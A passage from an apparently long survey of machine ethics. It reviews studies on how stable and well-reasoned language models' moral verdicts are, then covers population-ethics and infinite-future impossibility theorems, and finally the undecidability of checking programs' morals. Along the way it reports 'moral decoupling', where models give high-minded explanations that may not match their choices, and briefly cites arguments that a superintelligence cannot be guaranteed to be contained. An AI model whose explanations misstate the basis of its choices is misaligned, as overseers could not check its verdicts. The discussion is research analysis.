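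They also showed that developers can replace one ranking with another. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play six American citizens for each question, with ages, jobs and incomes drawn from census data, and recorded the votes. Then they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match these votes. Its agreement with the simulated majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The same training could have matched the model to any group's votes, including those of six racists. The researchers chose a citizens' assembly because, given their own views about fairness and democracy, they thought it a fair way to settle disputed questions.

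Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, even when different companies built the models. This agreement doesn't show that the utilities are morally right, because the models aren't independent of one another. The researchers suspect that they converge because they learned from much of the same text, in which case a bias in that text would appear in all of them.

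## Language models as moral judges

A model that ranks outcomes coherently may still judge actions poorly. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to shout at her brother wants a judgment of what she did rather than a ranking of outcomes.

### What reliability requires

Suppose Maya tells her mother a secret that her sister had asked her to keep. A reliable judge of Maya's action would meet four requirements:

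- It gives the same verdict when irrelevant details change. It makes no difference whether Maya told her mother on Tuesday or on Thursday.
- It gives a different verdict when relevant details change enough. Telling may be wrong if the sister was planning a surprise party, and right if she was planning to hurt herself.
- Its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct.
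- It recognises when it lacks information. If nobody has said what the secret was, it asks.

A model that called every action wrong would meet the first requirement perfectly and fail the second, so a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. But an unstable model must make mistakes, because two morally equivalent descriptions of a case have the same correct verdict, and a model that judges them differently is wrong about at least one. If its verdicts differ in 20% of such pairs, its average accuracy over the two descriptions can't exceed 90%, whatever the correct verdicts are.

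Researchers can therefore detect some errors without an answer key. But they need one to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which brings back the dispute over what should have counted as correct for Delphi.

### How often verdicts change

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured the stability of models' moral judgments using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each had to assign fault to the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in 11 ways.

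| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A small edit, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather | 7.5% |
| A remark that might sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A retelling in the first or third person, without the forum's own vocabulary | 24.3% |

Even when the researchers asked a model about the same unedited post three times, its verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts on average, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. Small edits therefore had little more effect than asking again, except possibly for GPT-4.1, where they changed 7.3% of verdicts.

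The retellings had a much larger effect. If they didn't change the moral facts, the models' average accuracy over the original and retold posts was at most about 88%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the retold posts and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a retelling can subtly change how much the people in a post seem to have intended or controlled. They also didn't ask humans to judge the retold posts, so we can't tell whether human verdicts would have changed as often. In the kidney surveys, people sometimes changed their answers even when the questions stayed the same.

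The remarks meant to sway the judge are harder to interpret. In one post, a man's girlfriend asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine has often given her severe anxiety, so he asks if she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic".

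He did the same thing in both versions, so a verdict on his action should not have changed. A verdict on him might reasonably change, because his certainty might be evidence that he hasn't considered her side. Other remarks are clearly evidence. If a narrator admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", a judge that ignored it would fail the second requirement. The 10.8% therefore includes both mistakes and reasonable changes of verdict.

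### Predicting which verdicts will change

The researchers also asked whether a model's uncertainty about a post predicts how easily its verdict will change. They took 200 posts, put each one to the model 15 times, and measured how widely the verdicts spread:

normalised entropy = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts, which is five here, and pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers divide equally among all five verdicts. If 10 of the 15 answers blame the narrator and five blame the other person, the result is about 0.4.

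To keep the test fair, the researchers calculated entropy from 14 of the answers and compared the remaining one with the verdict on the rewritten post. Verdicts changed more often when entropy was higher. The correlations in the main text run from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, though the abstract gives higher figures. At an entropy of 0.4, the fitted probability that rewriting would change the verdict was between 35% and 55%, depending on the model.

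A hospital or an employer could check a model's verdict by asking about several different descriptions of the case and passing the case to a person if the answers vary. This would be safer than repeating the same question, which would miss many unstable verdicts. At an entropy of only 0.05, where the model almost always gives the same answer, the fitted probability of an unstable verdict was still 15% to 25%.

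The tone of an explanation is an even worse guide. Third-person retellings changed the most verdicts, yet the models' explanations of those verdicts used more words like "clearly" and fewer like "perhaps". The difference was tiny, about one word in 1,200, but if tone were a useful signal of doubt, the explanations would have sounded less certain.

### Changing the instructions

A verdict can also depend on instructions that contain no information about the case. van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 100 unedited posts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1's verdicts had been the most consistent, but moving the instructions changed 39% of them.

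The researchers conclude that the form of the question matters more than the wording of the story. Their figures don't quite establish this, because they chose the 100 posts to include equal numbers of each verdict. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable, so the smaller set had a higher share of fragile cases. Even so, a developer wouldn't expect moving a paragraph of instructions to change who gets the blame.

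When the models saw only the post, with no instructions, they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of answers, compared with 38.2% when the instructions asked for a verdict first. Overall, 55% of verdicts changed. Some of these changes reflect the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into five categories, since two people who tried it agreed on only 66% of answers. They agreed on 89% when deciding only whether an answer blamed the narrator.

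Without instructions, 21% of answers gave no verdict, compared with 2% or less in the two altered formats that asked for one. Models can evidently withhold a verdict, but they rarely do so when asked for one. Some of the answers without a verdict offered only sympathy or practical advice, so not all of them show that the model had noticed a missing fact.

Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly steadier. On a larger sample, 19.4% of the verdicts from o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B changed. When the models rechecked their conclusions under every set of instructions, their verdicts agreed across the instructions 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck on the same posts, which suggests that hard cases cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. The gap therefore doesn't show that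 rechecking does harm.

### Whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. They concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini.

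The original prompt contained a statement that the model knew the trolley problem, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Himmelreich also tried describing the case in full, and asking whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Model | Original prompt | Case described in full | "Morally permissible?" |
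|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% |

With the original prompt alone, GPT-4o looks much less utilitarian than the reasoning models, mainly because it refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. It answered no only 17% of the time, and a refusal isn't a judgment that pulling the lever is wrong. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the words "Should I", which make the question a request for advice and may trigger a safety response. Those words can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o answered yes every time to the full description, which also contained them.

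The perfect stability in GPT-4o-mini's row is also misleading, because a judge that always gave the same answer would be just as stable. When Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" in another version, the model still answered "yes".

The original finding partly holds in the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge in front of it. With a full description, 71% of o3-mini's answers and 43% of o3's favoured pushing him, while none of GPT-4o's or GPT-4o-mini's did.

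GPT-4o-mini called pushing the man permissible 92% of the time but said that the user should do it at most 7% of the time. These answers don't contradict each other, since an act can be permissible without being required, though Himmelreich treats the prompts as equivalent. Anyone who tests a moral judge by rewording questions has to request the same kind of verdict each time.

On 5 March, 30% of GPT-4o's 1,000 answers to the original prompt were yes. Nine days later, the same version answered the same prompt 100 times, and 14% of its answers were yes. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the safety filters around the model, but Himmelreich did not record the technical identifier that might have confirmed this. An organisation that tests a model as a moral judge therefore can't assume that it will behave the same way a few months later,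 even if its name and version stay the same.

### Contradictions within one ethical view

A judge might change its verdicts because it is moving between moral theories, as many people do. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tests whether three small models (Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B) are consistent within one theory.

1. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shops.
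2. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the spirit of deontology, three in the spirit of utilitarianism and three in the spirit of virtue ethics.
3. They translated each answer into logical statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, using Gemini and human annotators.
4. They compared the three answers within each group, two at a time, and looked for contradictions.

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the deontological prompts about the woman with dementia, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, the tables add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%, and ten of those conflicts came from Llama-3.1-8B.

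Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts never named a theory for the models to follow and their wordings supported opposite conclusions. In one deontological prompt, lying to the mother violated a universal duty of truthfulness, while in another, telling her the truth put a rule above the duty to protect her. A model that gives weight to whichever duty the prompt mentions is sensitive to wording, but it isn't necessarily contradicting itself.

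Some of the conflicts are also debatable. Llama-3.1-8B produced one answer in which the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and another in which it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as conflicting because they translated the first as a description and the second as an obligation, but most readers would see two vague answers that roughly agree.

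A conflict between two answers about library funding is more convincing. Llama-3.1-8B described sending money to small rural branches as morally correct, then added that favouring the busy branches might also be justifiable. These answers conflict if "correct" means "required", as the researchers assumed, but not if it means "permitted". When answers leave this unclear, contradictions are hard to identify, and the answers are of little use to a library manager who has to choose.

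### Acceptable answers and good reasons

All these tests assess verdicts. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues argued that evaluators also need to know whether a model gives acceptable answers for the right reasons. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, summarise the argument as saying that existing tests show at most moral performance, not the moral competence that would justify relying on a model.

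The distinction matters in practice because a model's reasons affect its verdicts in new cases. Suppose a model condemns a payment to an official because the description contains the word "bribe". Its verdict is correct, but it might approve the same payment if someone called it a "facilitation fee". A model that condemned the payment because it bought an unfair decision would condemn it under either name.

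In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons models give with the choices they make. They put six well-known dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Other language models classified more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers. Among people the figure is about 20%, and roughly half are at the fourth stage, where they appeal to law and social order.

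For most models, the reasons fitted the choices fairly well. The association between them was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few models, mainly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and suggest that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them.

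A real mismatch of this kind would be serious, because nobody could check the model's verdict by reading its explanation. But Kohlberg's stages are a poor way to find one, because they classify the reasons for a choice, not the choice itself. In the Heinz dilemma, which the researchers used, a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Someone can appeal to universal principles and conclude that he should steal it because life matters more than property, or that he shouldn't because others need the drug just as much, so neither choice belongs to a lower stage. A clearer test would look for cases where a model's explanation supports one option but the model chooses the other.

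Kasat and colleagues also object that each model stays at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, which they take as a sign that it isn't responding to the problem. But a philosopher who appealed to principles in every case would stay at one stage too, even if the principles and verdicts differed each time.

### Scoring five skills

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. They scored GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash on each skill.

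In the first experiment, the models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 published moral scenarios, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each. They then showed 590 people pairs of answers and asked which answer showed more of each skill. They turned these choices into scores using the same kind of rule as the ETHICS dataset, with the human answers set at 0. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any skill. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer over the human one about 58% of the time.

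The researchers suspected that these scenarios were too easy, because people who write moral scenarios usually leave out irrelevant facts and use words like "steal" that point to the relevant ones. For the second experiment, they prepared 12 unpublished scenarios, removed the loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the human answers at picking out relevant features, and the other three showed no significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, meaning raters would prefer its answer to a human one about 41% of the time.

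This is useful evidence about the second requirement, because a judge can't respond to a relevant fact it has overlooked. However, the scenarios contained more irrelevant detail and were also new, whereas the models may have been trained on the published ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The gap is also modest, and the human answers in both experiments were the best of several.

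The raters may not have been good at recognising moral skill either. Kilov and colleagues included answers by professional philosophers in the second experiment, but the raters didn't prefer them to the public's. Philosophers may be no better at everyday cases, or the raters may have rewarded clear writing over careful thought.

Four of the six models were better than the human respondents at identifying missing information in the first experiment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash had a notable advantage in the second. In both experiments, the models and the humans were asked what else they would want to know. In real use, a judge has to think of asking for more information unprompted, and the Reddit experiment suggests that models seldom do this when told to give a verdict.

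### Whether the tests understate the models

Zhu and Lazar (Lazar also worked on the study of five skills) think recent research has been too pessimistic. They mainly criticize MoReBench, a 2025 test in which philosophers wrote 10 to 30 marking criteria for each moral dilemma. Models wrote an analysis of each dilemma, and another model checked which criteria the analysis met. Leading models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance.

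Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote one analysis, which would naturally leave some things out. No human wrote an analysis for comparison, so nobody knows whether 70% is a poor score. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' criteria covered.

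| Model | Criteria met by its analysis | Criteria covered by its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

This is strong evidence that models can identify which considerations bear on a clearly described dilemma, but weaker evidence that they judge well. As the last row shows, Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it is far smaller and its analyses were much worse. It also accounted for over half of the conflicts that Nokhiz and colleagues found. A model can list honesty and kindness as relevant every time and still weigh them differently when the wording changes.

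The models' lists also had 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. Most of the difference came from advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The counts were about equal for consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 points found only in the models' lists and 917 only in the philosophers'. Zhu and Lazar accept that people may dispute whether advice about reasoning counts as a moral consideration.

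They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rules by being too specific or combining several demands. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria were not general enough and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Some of the old criteria were probably unfair, but rewriting them made the test easier, and two language models determined how much easier. Afterwards Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. It seems more likely that the new test doesn't measure the difference between these models than that they are almost equally good at moral analysis, because a single sentence can easily meet a general criterion such as "considers the effect on the family".

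The optimistic and pessimistic papers differ less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model may fail when it has to work out what matters or ignore a distraction. They cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Together, the studies suggest that models are good at naming considerations when asked about a tidy case, but less reliable at finding them in a cluttered story and weighing them consistently. Most of the evidence for these weaknesses comes from older or smaller models than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer models may do better.

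### Values without norms

In August 2026 Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that most evaluations measure the wrong thing. They distinguish a model's values, meaning what it treats as important, from moral norms, the principles that turn values into verdicts. They define a separate task for each:

- The value problem: given a moral question q and a population π, predict P(j | q, π), the share of that population that would give each judgment j.
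- The norm problem: given a question q and a moral theory T, produce a judgment j and a justification r, where r validly derives j from T's principles and the morally relevant features of the case.

A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. In Transplant, a model solves the value problem if it predicts that most people would condemn the doctor for killing the visitor to save five patients. To solve the norm problem for a utilitarian theory that requires the best outcome, it has to add up the lives and conclude that she should operate. For a Kantian theory, it has to determine that the doctor would use the visitor merely as a means and conclude that she should not operate.

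Many tests give models questionnaires from moral psychology, which measure how much someone cares about things like harm, fairness and loyalty. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both get the highest score for caring about harm and still disagree about Transplant, so the score doesn't predict the verdict. Kierans and colleagues say that one recent benchmark defines moral reasoning as applying principles to reach a justified conclusion, but scores models on their pattern of concerns. They make a similar complaint about tests based on Kohlberg's stages, which would include *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*.

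Kierans and colleagues compare nine existing tests and find that none has everything a test of norms needs. Researchers have no shared, precise statement of what each moral theory requires, so every team writes its own version, and a model may pass one team's test of consequentialism and fail another's. Graders who read a model's reasoning can see whether it mentions a principle, but they often have no agreed way to decide whether it applied the principle correctly. Kierans and colleagues want ethicists from several traditions to help build a common set of principles and worked cases, and want researchers to report scores for values and norms separately.

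This would make tests more informative and avoid part of the dispute over what counts as a correct answer. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree on what it implies in a given case. But a hospital that wants a single verdict would still have to choose a theory or decide how to combine several. Theories also differ on which features of a case are relevant. If the doctor in Transplant had wounded the five patients herself, that would matter to some deontologists but not to a utilitarian who counts only survivors. An examiner therefore has to specify which theory the model should apply before marking it down for omitting that fact.

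## What has been proved about every moral formula

Better data or training might fix many of the faults in existing programs, but some limits apply to any formula. Arrow's theorem, for example, limits rules that combine people's rankings. Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum only if the same people exist whatever we do, and many decisions change who will exist. A climate policy affects where people live and whom they meet, and so which children are born.

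### Populations of different sizes

For a fixed population, total and average well-being give the same ranking, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change the order. They can disagree when the number of people varies. Suppose one world has 10 billion people at a well-being of 100, and another has 11 trillion people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living. The totals are 1 trillion and 1.1 trillion, so the second world ranks higher by total well-being. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, however good the lives of 10 billion people are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

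The zero of the scale, which made no difference to Harsanyi's sum, now matters too, because adding 10 to everyone's score gives a larger population 10 more points for each extra person. Somebody has to decide which lives are neither good nor bad for the people living them, and zero has to mark those lives.

Two other formulas avoid Parfit's result. One ranks outcomes by average well-being. The other subtracts a "critical level" from each person's well-being before adding, so an extra life raises the score only if its well-being is above that level.

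| Formula | 10 billion people at 100 | 11 trillion people at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 billion | 1,100 billion |
| Average | 100 | 0.1 |
| Total above a critical level of 1 | 990 billion | −9,900 billion |

Both also have an unpleasant result, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. They can rank adding a person who suffers above adding people with positive well-being. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 100. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 98.9, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 75. With a critical level of 1, adding the person at −10 lowers the total by 11, while adding 100 people at 0.5 lowers it by 50.

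Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no cleverer formula can satisfy everyone's intuitions. One of them uses four conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance Addition: if we make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good as before.
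- Inequality Aversion: if some people are at a high level and enough others are at a low one, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at any given level in between.
- Quality: there is some population with very high, equal well-being that is at least as good as any population in which everyone's well-being is positive but very low.

No transitive ranking meets all four:

1. Start with the population that Quality describes, say 10 billion people at 100.
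2. Raise them to 101 and add a huge number of people at 0.05. By Dominance Addition, this is at least as good.
3. Put everyone at 0.1 instead. By Inequality Aversion, this is at least as good as step 2 if the added group is large enough. Going by totals, about 20 trillion people would do.
4. Put everyone at 0.2. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better than step 3.
5. Everyone at 0.2 is therefore better than the original 10 billion at 100, which contradicts Quality.

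The total formula violates Quality. The average and critical-level formulas violate Dominance Addition because they count adding people at 0.05 as a loss. Someone could instead reject Inequality Aversion because they think no number of small gains makes up for losing the best things in life. They would then have to leave trillions of people at 0.05 so that 10 billion could stay at 101. The philosopher Larry Temkin questions transitivity, but without it no utility function can represent the ranking.

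In the 2021 joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Every known alternative has implications that many people find unacceptable, and intuitions about trillions of lives may be unreliable. The signatories disagreed about whether the conclusion is true, so the statement doesn't show that the total formula is correct, but it does mean that a designer can't dismiss the formula by pointing to the 11 trillion.

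### Futures without an end

A further problem arises if the future has no last generation. Suppose every generation's well-being is 1 or 0, and compare two futures:

- X: 1, 0, 1, 0, ...
- Y: 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

Both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't rank X and Y. The running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 for X and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 for Y, so X is ahead after every odd generation and level after every even one. One person might call X better because it is never behind, while another might call the two equally good because swapping neighbouring generations turns one into the other.

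The second answer is hard to combine with other principles, as Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, points out. A short version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose X and Y are equally good.
2. Put an extra generation at 1 in front of each. Both futures get the same addition, so they should still be equally good. But Y with a 1 in front is X, so X with a 1 in front is as good as X.
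3. X with a 1 in front is therefore also as good as Y, which is X with a 0 in front.
4. These two futures differ only in their first generation, which is better off in one of them, so that one should be better.

Anyone who calls X and Y equally good must therefore deny either that adding the same first generation to both leaves the comparison unchanged or that a gain for one generation always counts.

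We would like a ranking of all such futures to meet three conditions. It should be complete and transitive. It should treat generations alike, so that swapping the well-being of any two doesn't change a future's rank. And it should satisfy a Pareto principle, which says that a future is better if at least one generation gains and none loses.

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that rankings of this kind exist. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, under which we can pick one member from each set in any collection, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. Zame (2007) proved in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that some such axiom is unavoidable. For futures made of 0s and 1s, coin tosses illustrate the main idea. Suppose the ranking were regular enough for its results to have probabilities.

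1. Create two random futures by tossing a fair coin for every generation in each. The first is as likely to be better than the second as the other way round.
2. Swapping generations never changes the verdict. A theorem in probability says that if no finite number of swaps can affect an event of this kind, its probability is 0 or 1. The two futures can't each be certain to be better, so both probabilities are 0, and two random futures almost always tie.
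3. Some particular future F must therefore tie with almost every random future R.
4. Reverse the first coin toss in R. The altered future is just as random, so it almost always ties with F as well, and R ties with its altered version.
5. But R and its altered version differ only in the first generation, so one of them must be better.

The ranking's verdicts therefore can't have well-defined probabilities, which makes the ranking what mathematicians call non-measurable. The logician Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that, given a further assumption about very large sets, mathematics without the full axiom of choice is consistent with there being no non-measurable objects. Zame concludes that the ordinary axioms can't establish that the ranking exists, even with the weaker form of choice that suffices for almost all of economics. With the full axiom, we know that such a ranking exists, but nobody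 can define a particular ranking and prove that it meets all the conditions, so in this sense a programmer can't write one down.

Zame also claimed that any ranking that treats generations alike must leave almost all pairs of futures unranked or tied. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample. The error was in a preliminary theorem, and they confirm that Zame's results about the axiom of choice are sound.

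*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009, published as a journal article in 2010) reached the same conclusion by a different argument. It also uses a weaker Pareto principle, which requires the ranking to count a change as an improvement only when infinitely many generations gain.

The proof builds two futures from an infinite list of dates. In the first, people are well off from the first date until the second, from the third until the fourth, and so on. In the second, they are well off during the gaps. The list 1, 2, 3, ... produces X and Y. Deleting the first date makes the two futures almost trade places, which can reverse the ranking's verdict on them. Lauwers shows that whatever verdict the ranking gives for a list, we can delete dates so that the infinite list that remains gets the opposite verdict. Solovay's model of mathematics contains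 no collection of lists that behaves this way, so the ranking can't exist there either.

### Which condition to drop

Economists usually drop equal treatment and multiply each generation's well-being by a factor that shrinks with time, then add the results. If each generation counts 90% as much as the one before, X scores 5.26 and Y scores 4.74. This formula is explicit and ranks every pair of futures with bounded well-being. Frank Ramsey thought that discounting later people's enjoyment came from "weakness of the imagination", though he used a discount rate in some of his own calculations.

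Lauwers gives an example in which discounting future well-being favours destroying a forest. The forest can support every generation for ever at a well-being of 0.25. Alternatively, n generations can hold back, at a well-being of 0.1, and the next n can cut at full capacity, at a well-being of 1. The forest then dies, and every later generation gets 0. If each generation counts 1% less than the one before and n is 79, the destructive plan scores about 0.30 and the sustainable one 0.25, on a scale where a constant level of well-being scores that level. With a smaller discount, a destructive plan still scores higher, but the destruction comes later.

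The choice of discount rate also matters a lot. At 1.4% a year, a dollar invested now has to return $16 in 200 years to be worthwhile, compared with $206 at 2.7%.

Kenneth Arrow defended discounting out of the opposite worry. If an investment benefits every future generation for ever, treating all generations alike could require the first to sacrifice almost everything it has. This is a serious objection to an undiscounted sum, but it concerns how much the formula demands of people alive now. A designer could limit that demand directly instead of treating later lives as less important.

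Another option is to drop the Pareto principle. We could rank futures by their worst-off generation. This ranking is complete and explicit, and it treats generations alike. But a future in which one generation is at 0 and all the others are at 1 would tie with a future in which every generation is at 0.

The third option is to drop completeness, and the resulting rankings are easy to write down. One such rule counts a future as at least as good as another if its total up to some date is at least as high and none of its generations after that date is worse off. Lauwers applies this rule to three futures that all end up at 0.5 for ever. Before that, the first has 3,001 generations at 0.3, the second has 2,000 at 0.2, and the third has 1,000 at 0.1 followed by 1,000 at 0.3. They fall short of a future that is always at 0.5 by 600.2, 600 and 600, so the second and third are equally good and both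 are better than the first.

This rule does not rank X against Y, because each keeps having generations that are worse off than the other's. A slightly different rule compares the running totals and ranks X higher, so designers must still choose among the incomplete rankings. Lauwers recommends starting from an incomplete ranking and regards its gaps as a consequence of being unbiased between generations.

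### Values that may be incomparable

Some philosophers think a correct moral ranking would leave some options unranked against each other, even in a finite world. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual sign is that slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other. For example, a woman torn between careers in law and music may still be torn if the law job pays slightly more.

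Ruth Chang argues instead that the options in such cases are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they weren't exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. If we imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading up to Michelangelo, it would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible. John Broome thinks vagueness explains such cases better. It may be indeterminate which option is better, as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald.

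The theorems about infinite futures weaken the objection that a ranking with gaps must be unfinished, because nobody can write down a way to fill all the gaps while keeping the other conditions. They don't show that Raz or Chang is right, since they concern a single value measured by numbers.

A single score can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are comparable, but a set of scores can. In the opening section's example, state A scored 12 − 8k and state B scored 10, where k set the penalty for inequality between two people. If every k from 0.1 to 0.5 is reasonable, a machine could rank one state above another only when the first scores higher at every k in that range. A scores higher at 0.1 and B scores higher at 0.5, so neither is better. Raising both people in A by 0.1 produces a state that is better than A for every k but still not better than B, which is the pattern Raz describes.

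The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson applied this method to population size by using a range of critical levels. If every level from 0 to 1 is allowed, the 10 billion people at 100 and the 11 trillion at 0.1 are incomparable, because the table's first and last rows rank them in opposite orders. This avoids the contradiction in Arrhenius's theorem by weakening two of its conditions. The weaker versions require only that raising everyone's well-being and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse, and that no population in which everyone's well-being is below 1 is better than the 10 billion.

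Gaps in the ranking can leave a machine with a worse outcome if it treats each choice separately. It might exchange 10 billion people at 100 for the 11 trillion, since neither is better, and later exchange the 11 trillion for 9 billion people at 100 for the same reason. The final result is worse than the starting point at every allowed critical level. To avoid this, the machine would have to remember the options it had given up and refuse any exchange that left it with something worse than any of them.

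### Whether a program can check another program's morals

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as moral, no program could read the code of every other program and correctly report whether each will always behave morally.

The reason goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to check whether the second will stop. The second program would then run for ever if the answer was yes and stop if the answer was no, so either answer would be wrong.

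Suppose a medical robot runs a program P, which only does arithmetic, and gives its patient a lethal dose if P ever stops. The robot always behaves morally if and only if P runs for ever. If the regulator's checker worked on every program, it would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem generalises this argument to any property of the function a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. No method can determine for every program whether it has such a property. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine.

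In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes how far this extends, arguing that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so a general test for moral machines isn't necessarily impossible. The robot example, at least, works only if the checker must accept any program, including one that contains an arbitrary P. A regulator could refuse to license machines built that way.

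The result also leaves many individual programs that people can check. MedEthEx's rule covers 18 combinations of integers, so an ethicist can look at all 18 answers. If a program must finish within a minute and its input has a maximum length, a checker could in principle run it on every input. A regulator could also let the checker answer "don't know" and then reject any machine that gets this answer.

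An automated judge usually has an easier task than proving something about every program. A hospital, for example, might ask it which of a few treatments to give one patient. The judge can answer wrongly, but the halting problem doesn't prevent it from answering.

### How hard the theories are to compute

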